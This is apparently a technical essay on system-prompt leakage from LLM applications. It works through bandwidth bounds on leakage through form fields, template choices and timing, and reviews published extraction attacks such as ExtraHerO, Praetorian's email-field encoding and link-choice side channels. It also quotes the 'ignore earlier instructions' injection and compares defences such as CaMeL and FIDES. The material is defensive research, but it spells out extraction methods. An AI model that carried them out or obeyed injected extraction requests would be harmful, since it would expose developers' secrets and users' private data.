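A system prompt of 4,000 tokens has about 16,000 characters. Plain English text is usually stored at 8 bits per character, so the prompt takes up 128,000 bits. But English is very predictable, and a common estimate is that it carries only about 1 bit of information per character, or 16,000 bits for the whole prompt. The table shows the fewest requests that could recover the prompt under each assumption.

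| What the attacker reads in each response | Bits per response | Requests at 8 bits per character | Requests at 1 bit per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field of 100 characters | 800 | 160 | 20 |
| A valid email address with 64 free letters and digits | 331 | 387 | 49 |
| A choice among eight templates | 3 | about 42,700 | about 5,300 |
| A yes or no | 1 | 128,000 | 16,000 |

(The email row counts 36 possible characters, since most mail systems ignore the difference between capitals and small letters. Each character then carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits.)

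Checking that an email field holds a valid address would have blocked Praetorian's Base64 string. But the part before the @ sign can still hold encoded text, so the check only raises the minimum number of requests from 160 to 387. Hexadecimal, which writes each character of the prompt as two letters or digits, would probably be easier for a model to produce. It fits 32 characters of the prompt into each address and takes 500 requests, which a script could send in an afternoon.

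The leak shrinks most when the output is limited to a menu. A choice among eight templates carries less than a hundredth as much information as the email address, and so does a closed type such as the router shop's eight ticket categories. But capacities add up when a response contains several choices. A ticket with eight categories, four priority levels and a yes/no box has 64 possible combinations, so it carries 6 bits instead of 3, which halves the minimum number of requests to about 21,300.

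The figures in the last column are harder to achieve with a text field than with a menu. To get the whole prompt through the field in 20 requests, the model would have to compress the text almost perfectly as it wrote, which is far beyond what an LLM can do unaided. With a menu, the attacker can do the equivalent work himself by using another language model to predict how the prompt is likely to continue, then asking which of eight groups of continuations is right. Predictable passages would then take few requests.

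### Why real attacks need more requests than the minimum

These numbers are lower bounds, and a real attack would need more requests because models make mistakes in copying and counting. The attacker can identify a passage by the words before it instead of by its position, as Mindgard did with Sora 2, but this is ambiguous when the prompt repeats a phrase. With a menu, the attacker also has to get the model to work out the correct choice every time without showing its working.

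Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, extend the bound to attackers who accept some risk of failure. If the secret is one of K equally likely texts, each response leaks I bits about it on average, and the attacker tolerates a probability ε of getting it wrong, then

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

With the eight templates, an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of failure lowers the minimum only from about 42,700 to about 38,400.

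The paper puts more emphasis on a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, which can't be right for every kind of secret. If the secret is a single yes or no and the model answers truthfully, one query reveals it without error. The shorter formula would give ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand, a problem the longer formula doesn't have.

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested seven models with three kinds of attack, including system-prompt leakage. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred if they also saw the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, and a few dozen if they saw the model's reasoning. These results support hiding both the scores and the reasoning.

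It also shows that capacity is often not what limits an attacker. An ordinary chat answer has room for thousands of bits, so a handful of queries would have been enough if capacity were the only limit. The attackers needed a thousand because most of their attempts didn't get the model to comply. Narrowing the output increases the number of queries an attack needs only once the capacity is small enough to limit the attacker.

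### Has anyone extracted a prompt through template choice alone?

There doesn't seem to be a published case of hidden text leaking through the choice of template. An attacker would have to make the model's action depend on a fact about the hidden text, so that one template appears if the fact is true and another if it is false. Several results make this plausible, but none fully demonstrates it.

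Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) describe a very similar attack in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*. In one example, the assistant replies with a harmless joke if a password contains a certain letter and with a weather update if it doesn't. They claim that about n yes/no questions recover an n-bit secret, such as an API key, with over 99% success. That would nearly match the theoretical minimum, which is surprising given how often models refuse or make mistakes. This is weak evidence, because the tests only simulated a hypothetical company's assistant and the paper gives few details about them.

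Serpa and colleagues noticed a related effect while trying to extract their random 16-character string. The system prompt told each model not to confirm or deny guesses, but with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whether the model refused or complied could indicate whether a guessed fragment was in the string. They say this "could enable" extraction, but don't claim to have done it.

If confirming one more character at a time worked reliably, finding all 16 letters and digits would take about 500 guesses on average, whereas guessing them all at once means searching about 5 × 10²⁸ possibilities. A locked-down interface wouldn't necessarily hide the result of each guess. If a refusal produces the generic help message and compliance produces an action template, the user can tell them apart.

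#### Choosing among links

The best measurements of leakage through choices come from agents that browse the web. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, set up a web page offering an agent several references on different topics. The agent followed the one that suited its task, and the owner of the page learned something about the task from the request. The agent never wrote any private text into an address. (ZombieAgent also used a menu of addresses, but its instructions told ChatGPT to spell out data with them.)

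With four references, a choice can convey at most 2 bits. The agents made a visible choice in 98.7% of trials, and in 93.8% of those the researchers correctly identified what the agent was looking for. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong references, each visible choice carried about 1.6 bits, so noise removed only about a fifth of the capacity. Lampson had already made the general point that suitable coding can get information through a noisy channel reliably, just more slowly.

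The researchers also tested signals that a developer might overlook. When they inferred the agent's choice from how long it waited between requests, they were right in 58.6% of the trials with a signal, compared with 25% for guessing. So k should include not only the options on the menu but also delays and error messages, if the attacker can observe them.

Liang and colleagues then built an automated attack that asks increasingly specific questions. It recovered the concepts in users' queries with an average F1 of 0.89, a score that combines the share of concepts it found with the share of its guesses that were right. On one of the two datasets, it needed only 6.5 choices per query. Even with 16 references to choose from each time, 6.5 choices carry only 26 bits. That is enough to find a topic in a well-organised tree of possibilities, but only enough for about three characters of a system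 prompt at 8 bits each.

This attack is therefore good evidence that a model's choices leak information about its input, but it gives little reason to think they can leak a long text. The agents were choosing what was useful for their task, which they are good at, and were not asked to find a character at a given position in a text, such as the 8,200th. Four existing defences changed the attack's F1 by less than 0.03 because the requests contained no private text for them to detect.

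### What happened when researchers hid part of the output?

Li and colleagues tested how well extraction works when the attacker sees only part of the output, but none of their tests used an output as narrow as a menu.

The first test used an existing, simple attack on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts were about 100 tokens long and only described a persona. The second and third levels added output formats, tools and multi-step logic, and the fourth added defences against extraction. The fifth consisted of real prompts of over 4,000 tokens, taken from commercial services and public collections of leaked prompts. The attack did gradually worse as the prompts became more complex, but length, structure and defences changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

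A pilot study then varied f. GPT-4o had to produce its reasoning, a record of its tool calls and a final answer, and a script deleted everything except the final answer. Extraction became less successful, especially on the measure that compares the meaning of whole sentences. This was a mild restriction, because the final answer was still free text with room for the prompt. The attack also hadn't been adapted to the script, and an attacker who knew about it could have asked for the prompt in the final answer.

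#### The six agents

The main test used the six agents that typed their answers into a malicious web page. Li's group compared ExtraHerO with five earlier attacks, including the plain request. The table gives the share of structural keywords that each attack recovered and the sentence similarity to the true prompt.

| Agent | Keywords, plain request | Keywords, best earlier attack | Keywords, ExtraHerO | Similarity, plain request | Similarity, ExtraHerO |
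|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent (phone) | 0% | 0% | 77% | 59% | 82% |
| AppAgent (phone) | 0% | 7% | 33% | 53% | 83% |
| BrowserUse (web) | 0% | 27% | 27% | 54% | 86% |
| SeeAct (web) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 56% | 78% |
| Agent-S (PC) | 0% | 9% | 35% | 63% | 87% |
| UFO (PC) | 0% | 3% | 17% | 56% | 79% |

PRSA, which reconstructs a prompt from the assistant's description of itself, recovered nothing on any agent, and neither did the plain request. The other three earlier attacks recovered a few prompts on some agents, and one matched ExtraHerO on BrowserUse. ExtraHerO usually recovered far more, with an average of 32%.

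The text field had room for long answers, so lack of space doesn't explain why the simple attacks failed. The paper attributes the failures to safety filters and to agents misunderstanding the request. The contrast with ExtraHerO suggests that restricting an agent's output stops attackers who try only once but is much less effective against those who keep adjusting their questions.

#### How far can the scores be trusted?

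The similarity scores make failed attacks look partly successful. Across all the attacks and agents, the 24 cases in which an attack recovered no keywords still had similarity scores of 53% to 74%. The plain attack's one-sentence result from AppAgent scored 53% even though it contained nothing from the prompt. A similarity of 80% should therefore be compared with a baseline of at least 50%, not zero.

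Li and colleagues introduced the keyword score because word-matching measures can mislead too. In their example, a sentence that forbids an agent to read the user's calendar scores much higher on those measures than a correct paraphrase of the instruction to read it.

The keyword score is better but rough, because the LLM's lists of keywords seem to vary. On UFO, one attack's 3.33% looks like 1 keyword out of 30, while ExtraHerO's 17.07% looks like 7 out of 41. Unless these figures are averages over several runs, the attacks on the same agent were graded on different lists. Small differences between attacks mean little, though the gap between 0% and 77% on MobileAgent is too large for different lists to explain.

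A more serious limitation is that the chatbots and the agents all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may be better at refusing, but they are also better at following complicated instructions and copying text accurately, so their percentages could be higher or lower.

#### Adding an instruction not to disclose

Li's group also added an instruction to the chatbots' system prompts to ignore requests for their contents. ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. That left it level with a much simpler attack that asks the model to continue from the typical opening words of a system prompt, which scored 14.8%. (ExtraHerO's score without the instruction was only 30.9% in the main chatbot test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the two tests probably used different sets of prompts.)

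Sentence similarity fell only from 81% to 73%. In relative terms, the instruction removed about 71% of the recovered keywords but only 11% of the similarity. In JustAsk, Zheng and colleagues found that a plain sentence forbidding disclosure lowered similarity by 6%. Because similarity can stay high when most keywords are lost, such sentences may protect the specific content of a prompt better than that figure suggests.

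The instruction had no such effect on the two attacks that work only from the model's description of itself. Their keyword scores rose slightly, from about 1% to 2% and from 5% to 7%, so they recovered little with or without it. Li and colleagues note that none of the attacks, including their own, was designed to get past a defence. An attacker who knew about the instruction might do better than 14.6%.

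### Does a partial copy help with later attacks?

A narrow output may still let an attacker recover part of a prompt, so it matters how useful a partial prompt is. Li and colleagues tested this by using extracted prompts in a second attack, a prompt injection that tried to make the chatbot print a set phrase. The injection worked 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with ExtraHerO's version of the prompt included.

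Much of this gain may have nothing to do with the extracted text, because the two injections were also worded differently. The version without a prompt told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which is one of the best-known injections and one models learn to resist. The version with a prompt asked the model to print the phrase to confirm that it had received the text that followed.

One of the earlier attacks works as a rough control. It recovered only 0.3% of the keywords, so its extractions contained almost nothing of the real prompts, but including them still raised the success rate to 40.7%. The more relevant comparison is therefore probably between 40.7% and 76.7%, which is still a sizeable difference. However, success didn't always rise with the amount recovered, as an attack that recovered 10% of the keywords helped slightly more than one that recovered 20%.

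The test on agents has a clearer mechanism. The attacker ran a website and wanted visiting agents to abandon their tasks. A chatbot read the extracted prompt and picked out the name of the agent's action for stopping, which takes very few bits to leak. The page then told the agent to do only that. According to the paper, ExtraHerO's extractions improved these attacks by an average of 30.5% over the earlier ones. The attacks worked less well on BrowserUse, but its leaked tool list included an action for opening a tab, which the researchers could use to send the agent to a dead-end page.

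### More requests mean more chances to notice

A narrow output helps a developer mainly by forcing an attacker to send more requests. Suppose an application allows each account 100 requests a day. Copying the 16,000-character prompt through a 100-character field would take two days, but copying it through a choice among eight templates would take over a year. Because the system prompt is usually the same for everyone, an attacker with 427 accounts could split the work and finish in a day, but opening that many accounts is conspicuous.

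Long extractions also leave a pattern in the user's queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that uses only those queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a classifier then labels the linked queries as a likely extraction or not. In tests with multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack, with a false-positive rate between 1.34% and 3.42%. When it screened queries from two attacks that adapt to the responses they get, almost nothing leaked.

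Those false-positive rates are low for a research result but could be a burden in practice. If they apply to whole conversations and one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the developer would get at least 134 false alarms for each real one. AdvGuard also wasn't tested on anything like Praetorian's attack, in which every query looked like a request to add a user. An honest administrator adding twenty colleagues would also send twenty similar requests. The detector isn't designed to catch attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, or instructions that arrive in documents or tool results.

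Narrowing the output is more effective against a third party who plants instructions. The woman who wrote the router review can't send thousands of requests, because she depends on customers whose conversations include her review. If her only channel were a choice among eight values, she would get 3 bits from each conversation. She might reconstruct the system prompt over many conversations, but each customer has a different staff note, so she would learn very little about any one of them.

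But the most valuable contents of the system prompt may be very short. If the shop's customer assumes that the secret refund limit is a whole number of pounds between 0 and 100, there are 101 possibilities. Three replies, each chosen from eight templates, can distinguish 512 possibilities, so three could be enough. A rate limit would not stop three requests, and a detector that looks for a pattern across queries would have only three queries to examine.

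## What does an attacker gain from hidden instructions?

The router shop's refund limit could leak in three template replies, but whether that matters depends on what a customer could do with the number. OWASP thinks a leaked system prompt does little harm unless something else is wrong with the application, while academic papers often treat prompts as valuable property that a competitor could copy, or argue that a leaked prompt makes later attacks easier. Little measured evidence supports any of these views, and what an attacker gains varies a lot with the kind of hidden text.

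### Is a system prompt a secret?

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Putting a database password in the prompt is a mistake in itself. So is relying on the model to enforce rules about which users are administrators, since an attacker might get the model to ignore those rules without ever reading them. OWASP adds that attackers who never see the prompt's wording can still work out many of its rules by watching how the application responds.

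In one OWASP example, a bank's chatbot prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP says that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it, but this works only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, it doesn't need to be secret.

The router shop's refund limit fits OWASP's view less well. Suppose the shop's payment software blocks refunds above £40, so nothing is wrong with its security. A customer who learns the limit still can't get £41, but he can hold out for £40 when he would have settled for £15. The leak alone costs the shop money, as would a leak of the lowest price a sales assistant may accept.

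In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list, which replaces this entry with a broader one called "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the new entry also covers tool definitions and retrieved policy text. It describes a leak mainly as something that makes other weaknesses worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical. The advice may also have softened slightly. The 2025 entry ruled out using hidden text to control who may do what, whereas SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, advises against making it the *sole* control.

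Hidden context exposure ranks eighth of the ten risks, but its rank is weak evidence of how much harm such leaks do. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight came from a vote among practitioners, and the rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. Those databases probably contain few prompt leaks because vendors often don't regard such leaks as vulnerabilities, as OpenAI's reply to Mindgard's Sora 2 report suggests.

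### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic publishes the core prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps on its *System prompts* page, which is consistent with OWASP's view. Willison notes that the archive goes back to July 2024. The prompt in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) opens with the names of current models and the ways to use them, which is hardly sensitive. Anthropic presumably decided that attackers would gain little from reading it.

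The published text is incomplete, though. Willison found that it left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which he obtained by asking Claude for them. He later found that instructions for ending a conversation were also missing. According to Claude, they belonged to a set of extra blocks, for features such as memory and web search, that the application adds after the core prompt. A model's account of its own input can contain mistakes, but the missing tool descriptions support this one.

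Anthropic's published prompts also apply only to its consumer chat product, not to its API, where each business writes its own prompt and may well have included something sensitive. They are therefore good evidence that a company can write a prompt that is safe to disclose, but we can't infer from them how many companies have done so.

Some people who want the hidden text aren't attackers. xAI had published Grok's prompts on GitHub, and one of its staff said that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that the published history didn't include that line. Users had a legitimate interest in reading it, and what it said embarrassed xAI.

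### Could a competitor copy the product?

Li and colleagues describe the system prompt as key intellectual property and warn that an attacker who obtains it could replicate the service at almost no cost. Other researchers have designed watermarks that would help an owner prove that someone copied a prompt.

A prompt can be a large part of a product. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. OpenAI says the feature runs on custom system instructions that it wrote with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. Willison asked ChatGPT for these instructions in several ways, got the same text each time, and posted it. He remarked that OpenAI mostly no longer seems to try to prevent this kind of extraction. A competitor could have used the wording the same day, but would still have needed a comparable model and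 a way to attract students.

Some companies publish their prompts. Mistral released the source code of its coding agent, Vibe, in December 2025 under a licence that permits commercial reuse, with the main prompts in separate files. OpenAI and Google also publish the prompts of their command-line coding tools. All three companies sell access to their own models, so they have less to lose than a small firm whose whole product is a prompt on top of someone else's model.

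#### Does a copy behave like the original?

Li and colleagues tested whether an extracted prompt is good enough to reproduce a service. They ran one copy of a chatbot on the true prompt and another on the extracted prompt, then compared the answers to ten questions. On average, prompts from their attack, ExtraHerO, scored only 2.3% better than prompts from earlier attacks.

That gap is surprisingly small, given how much less of the prompts the earlier attacks had recovered. This is probably because the questions had to suit every chatbot, so they were generic, such as what the assistant's role is or how it would approach a task. None of them would have tested whether a copied warehouse assistant reorders stock at the right time.

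The test on agents was harder because it also compared the actions that the original and the copy chose on web tasks. Copies made from the earlier attacks' prompts often wrote text similar to the original's, but most completely failed to choose the same actions. ExtraHerO's copies improved on this by an average of 34.3% on the paper's measures of functionality. Copying an agent from a good extraction therefore looks feasible, though at least one of the six agents tested, BrowserUse, wasn't secret to begin with because it is a public project on GitHub.

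The paper doesn't describe any business that lost customers to a copy. Copying a service also usually takes more than its prompt. The warehouse assistant's functions for checking and reordering stock, for example, are useless without the warehouse's database. The property argument is strongest for products that consist of little besides the prompt, such as customised chatbots sold on a marketplace.

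### Does a leaked prompt help with later attacks?

Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker can learn from a leaked prompt which instructions take priority, what exceptions the safety rules allow and what makes the model refuse. If he learns that the model gives detailed answers in an educational context, he can pretend to be a teacher. The prompt they extracted from Claude Code contains a similar rule, which allows help with authorised security testing and hacking competitions but forbids help with destructive techniques, so an attacker would know to claim authorisation.

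This conclusion comes from reasoning, not measurement, and the advantage may be small. Claiming to be authorised is a fairly obvious thing to try, even for someone who hasn't seen the rule. Reading the prompt mostly saves the attacker some experimenting, which matters more if the application limits or might detect his attempts.

Only one test, by Li and colleagues, measured this gain directly. The success rate of prompt injections rose from 13% to 77% with the best extracted prompt, though part of the rise probably came from the different wording. The test used only one model, GPT-4o, and asked it to print a harmless phrase. A model has little reason to resist that, so the 77% doesn't show how likely a leaked prompt is to help someone get a refund approved or a private note sent out. The paper's text also gives the smallest gain as 6.67%, which doesn't match its table.

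Their website test on agents is a cleaner comparison because the two injections were nearly identical. The main difference was that one named the agent's own action for stopping, and that one worked much better. An exact tool name probably helps because it gives the agent a specific action to take instead of a vague order to interpret.

But a developer can't count on keeping tool names secret. Claude listed its tools when Willison asked, and HiddenLayer got several models to copy out their tool definitions. Developers are safer assuming that an attacker knows the names and making each tool check whether the current user is allowed to take the requested action.

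### Which hidden text does the most harm?

The table gives a rough ranking from least to most harmful.

| Hidden text | What a reader gains | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tone and format | Almost nothing, since users see the results anyway | No protection needed |
| Tool definitions | Exact names and parameters for a later injection | Tools that check permissions themselves |
| Business rules | A better bargaining position, or a way around a check | Code that applies the rule without showing it to the model |
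| Unshown reasoning | Anything the model copied from its input, and clues about how to steer it | Removing sensitive text from the input |
| Other people's data | The data itself | Fetching only what the task needs and the user may see |
| Credentials | Access to another system | Keeping them in the application's code |

The order of the last two is debatable. A single password can open a database with thousands of people's records, but the password's owner can change it once he notices the leak, while nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.

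OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who extracts a tool's credentials from a system prompt and uses them elsewhere. In demonstrations, researchers have extracted credentials from other parts of a model's input. PromptArmor got an API key from a user's private Slack messages, and Checkmarx got one from a developer's working environment. These demonstrations show that real products put such keys where a model can read them.

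Narrowing the output does little to protect a credential, because credentials are short. A key of 20 random letters and digits contains about 119 bits. An attacker who sees only which of eight templates was chosen learns at most three bits per request, so extracting the key takes at least 40 requests, compared with thousands for a long system prompt. Even with a limit of 100 requests a day, the attacker could in principle get the key in one day.

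*Reasoning.* Unshown reasoning is hard to rank because it can contain any of the other kinds of text. OpenAI tells developers to hide it because its safety training is weaker, so the company is worried about what users might read. Attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests also needed far fewer queries when they could see the reasoning, which is a security reason to hide it. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide, reports that the new list also includes reasoning among the places where sensitive information leaks. Reasoning may also have commercial value, since a competitor could train its own model on it.

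Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for users to check what a model did. When a user appeared to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, Willison couldn't tell whether the text was genuine. The model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search, and xAI didn't show how the model reached its answer.

### What should stay out of the model's input?

If disclosing something would do harm, the best protection is not to give it to the model, because an attacker can't extract text the model doesn't have, whatever encoding or output channel they try.

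Credentials are easy to keep out of the model's input. When the model calls a tool, it only has to write the arguments, and the application can add the password as it sends the request. The assistant works as before, and no injection can make the model write out the password unless a tool result puts it in the input.

Business rules take more work. The router shop could delete the refund limit from the prompt and give the model a refund tool whose code approves or rejects each amount. A customer could still search for the limit by trial and error, and seven requests would be enough if each one halved the range. But if the shop allows only one refund per ticket, a customer who asks for £20 and gets it can't try again on that ticket. OWASP recommends moving permission checks into ordinary code because code applies a rule the same way every time and leaves a record that people can audit.

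Other people's data is the hardest to remove because the model often needs it. For example, an assistant has to read email to summarise it. The application can at least avoid fetching documents that the current user isn't allowed to see. HackerDNA attributes most real leaks to companies connecting their assistant to a shared drive that contains too much. Such leaks don't require an attacker. HackerDNA gives no figures, but its explanation is plausible.

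If an assistant retrieves only text that its user is allowed to read, a user who extracts that text learns nothing he couldn't have looked up. This check doesn't stop a third party from stealing the text. In the attacks on Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Rovo, the assistants leaked material that their users were entitled to read. OWASP's advice to assume that hidden text will be discovered is therefore practical for a system prompt but much less practical for a mailbox, because people use the assistant there to work with the sensitive text.

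How much a developer should spend on protection depends on what is left in the input. The router shop doesn't need to protect its instructions on politeness. Once the refund limit is in code, the main thing left to protect is the staff note about the customer. The model probably doesn't need the note to open a ticket about evening dropouts, so the shop could fetch it only for conversations that need it, such as a dispute about an earlier call. Those conversations justify spending money on controlling where the model can write.

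## Which restrictions close a write channel, and which only narrow it?

Taking sensitive text out of the model's input is the surest protection, but some of it often has to stay, so the developer has to restrict what the model can write. A restriction closes a channel if the attacker would read the same thing whatever the hidden text contained, and only narrows it if the hidden text can still affect what he reads. The form-filling assistant that Praetorian tested is a good test case for each restriction because its developers had already locked down everything except the fields.

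### Length limits and format checks

A length limit does the least, because it only makes the attacker send more requests.

An email address that passes a format check can still carry encoded text before the @ sign, even if the developer requires the company's own domain after it. Checks work better on values that can vary less. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an age, which has to be between 0 and 120. That leaves 121 possible values, or just under 7 bits.

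Yu's group tested format and value checks on the text that tools return to an agent. Before the agent uses a tool's result, an LLM states what data the agent needs, in what format and within what limits. The LLM then extracts that data, and the agent sees nothing else from the result. The group tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while injected text tries to make them do something else. Under the strongest attack on the model gpt-oss-120b, the extraction step reduced the share of cases in which the injected action went through from 26% to 4.5%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 62% to 55%.

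A second step, which removes any text that triggers a tool call, cut the attack rate to 0.5% and the share of tasks completed to 48%. On Qwen3-32B, the two steps together cut task completion from 84% to 45%, too large a drop for most products.

These figures apply only loosely to form fields, because they come from checks on text entering the model, and an LLM does the checking. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness that also affects form fields. If a user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and a poisoned record gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the address passes because it is valid. A format check tests only the format of a value, so a wrong or stolen value can pass it.

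### Closed types

If a field accepts only values from a short list, the hidden text can affect only which value the model picks. A field for the new user's role, with four options, carries 2 bits. The device search could similarly accept only the names of devices the company owns. With 1,000 devices, each search would carry about 10 bits, compared with several hundred for a free-text search term. Users could then search for part of a name only if the application offered a separate, ordinary search box for that.

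The name and email fields can't become closed types, because the form exists to add people who aren't on any list yet.

Software outside the model has to enforce the list. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), most model providers support this with a feature called "structured outputs". This feature doesn't help with fields that the schema declares as strings.

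Numeric fields need a maximum too. Without one, a model could use the field for free text by writing a passage as a row of character codes. A 100-digit whole number carries 332 bits, about as much as a valid email address.

### Values copied from the user's message

A developer could also accept only values that appear in the message the user typed. When a user asks for an account for John and gives John's address, the application finds that address in the message and accepts it. It would reject an encoded piece of the system prompt because that text isn't in the message. Nobody seems to have published a test of this rule in an LLM application, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

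The rule keeps new text out of the field, but the model still chooses which part of the message to copy, and that choice can carry information. An attacker could type one address for each letter of the alphabet and ask the model to copy the one that matches the next letter of the system prompt, much as ZombieAgent did with prepared web addresses. A 2,000-character message contains about 2 million stretches of text, so each choice carries at most 21 bits.

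The developer can remove the choice by having ordinary code, instead of the model, search the message for email addresses. If the code finds one, it fills in the field, and if it finds several, it asks the user to pick. The value then depends only on what the user typed and clicked, so this field no longer leaks anything. Lampson's solution, to let the customer determine the bill, was similar.

This restriction removes the inference and reformatting that made an LLM attractive. A user can't ask for an account for "the colleague I mentioned earlier" unless the code also searches the user's earlier messages. Someone dictating an email address might say "at" and "dot", and someone searching for a device might misspell it. Code can do some of the reformatting, such as turning "next Tuesday" into a date. But code can't reliably find names in a sentence, so a model would have to pick them out,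 and the name field would still leak a little information through that choice.

A copied value can also be wrong. If a user pastes text from a malicious web page that contains an attacker's address, the address is now in the user's message and passes the check.

### A separate model that never receives the prompt

A model has to write free text such as names and summaries, but that model doesn't need the secrets in its prompt. The developer can use two models. The first receives the full system prompt and the user's message, and outputs only an intent from the fixed list. The second receives the message, the chosen intent and a short description of the fields, and fills in the form.

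If an attacker now asks the second model to write the first paragraph of the conversation in the email field, it may well obey. He gets only the description of the fields, which the developer wrote assuming users would read it, because the rest of the system prompt isn't in that model's input. This limit doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so it should also hold for future models. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of it on a form-filling assistant, though.

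The choice of intent still depends on the first model. With three intents and a help message to choose from, that choice can leak 2 bits per request. The developer could close this channel too by choosing the intent with a model that hasn't seen any secrets. This assistant probably doesn't need secrets to recognise a request to add a user.

The separation fails if secret text reaches the second model by another route, such as a shared memory, a tool result or a free-text note from the first model. In the router shop, the model that writes the ticket summary would need the customer's message and the list of categories, but not the refund limit or the staff note.

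Running two models also costs time and money, and any rule the second model really needs has to move into its public instructions.

*PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a related method for ordinary chatbots. It compares how likely an answer is with and without the system prompt to judge whether the answer reveals anything about that prompt. If so, it generates a new answer from a dummy prompt, which has the same structure but only general instructions. The attacker gets a normal-looking reply, which reveals less than a refusal would. But this protects only against leaks that the detector catches. A model that fills in forms can use the dummy prompt every time, since an email address shouldn't depend on the developer's secrets.

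### How do the published designs treat free text?

Several research groups have published designs that restrict what an LLM application can do instead of relying on the model to behave as intended. These designs resemble the restrictions above but differ in how they handle free text.

The strict form of the action-selector pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doesn't let the model write any free text. Their example of a furniture shop's chatbot goes further and scores how similar each customer message is to a list of permitted requests, so it may refuse a harmless request that the developers didn't foresee. The looser form lets the model fill in placeholders, and Praetorian's target worked much like this when it leaked.

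CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, allows more complicated tasks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of it, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short, restricted Python program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and extracts the values the plan needs.
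3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that looks at the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An injection in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message. The system therefore allows free text as a parameter, subject to rules about where it came from and who may read it.

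FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar labels. It hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. The FIDES planner, however, may open a variable. Its later actions then count as influenced by untrusted text, so the policies block more of them.

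In a design by Jacob's group, an isolated model reads the untrusted text and may pass only integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. In one of their three test agents, an online shopper, the isolated model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The shopping model uses the median scores and never reads the reviews themselves. The router shop could handle its public reviews the same way.

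The table shows the published results. Percentages in the last two columns compare an undefended agent with a defended one.

| Design | Free text | Successful injections | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | None, or placeholders that the model fills | Not measured | Not measured |
| CaMeL | Tagged, then checked at each tool call | Nearly all stopped | "Comparable", or up to 30% lower |
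| FIDES with policies (GPT-4o) | Hidden in variables, then checked at each tool call | 152 cases → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Type restriction, shopping (GPT-4o) | Never reaches the acting model | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Type restriction, calendar (GPT-4o) | Kept in a variable the acting model can't read | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Type restriction, bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Never reaches the acting model | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

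*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo comparable to that of an undefended agent, but Kolluri and colleagues write that defences of this kind, including CaMeL, reduce completed tasks by up to 30%. Both could be true, since 30% is the worst case, though "comparable" seems generous.

The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. The security came from the policies, because a basic agent with the same policies also stopped every attack. But that agent completed only 42% of its tasks, so the hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. They recovered more with better models; in the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1.

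Kolluri's group objects that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents. In practice, an undefended agent that can send money or email needs a person to approve its actions, and the benchmark doesn't count those approvals. FIDES needs approval only when an action breaks a policy. The group's own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning, and it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help. The objection is fair for agents that do consequential work, but less so for a form-filling assistant, whose user already reviews every form.

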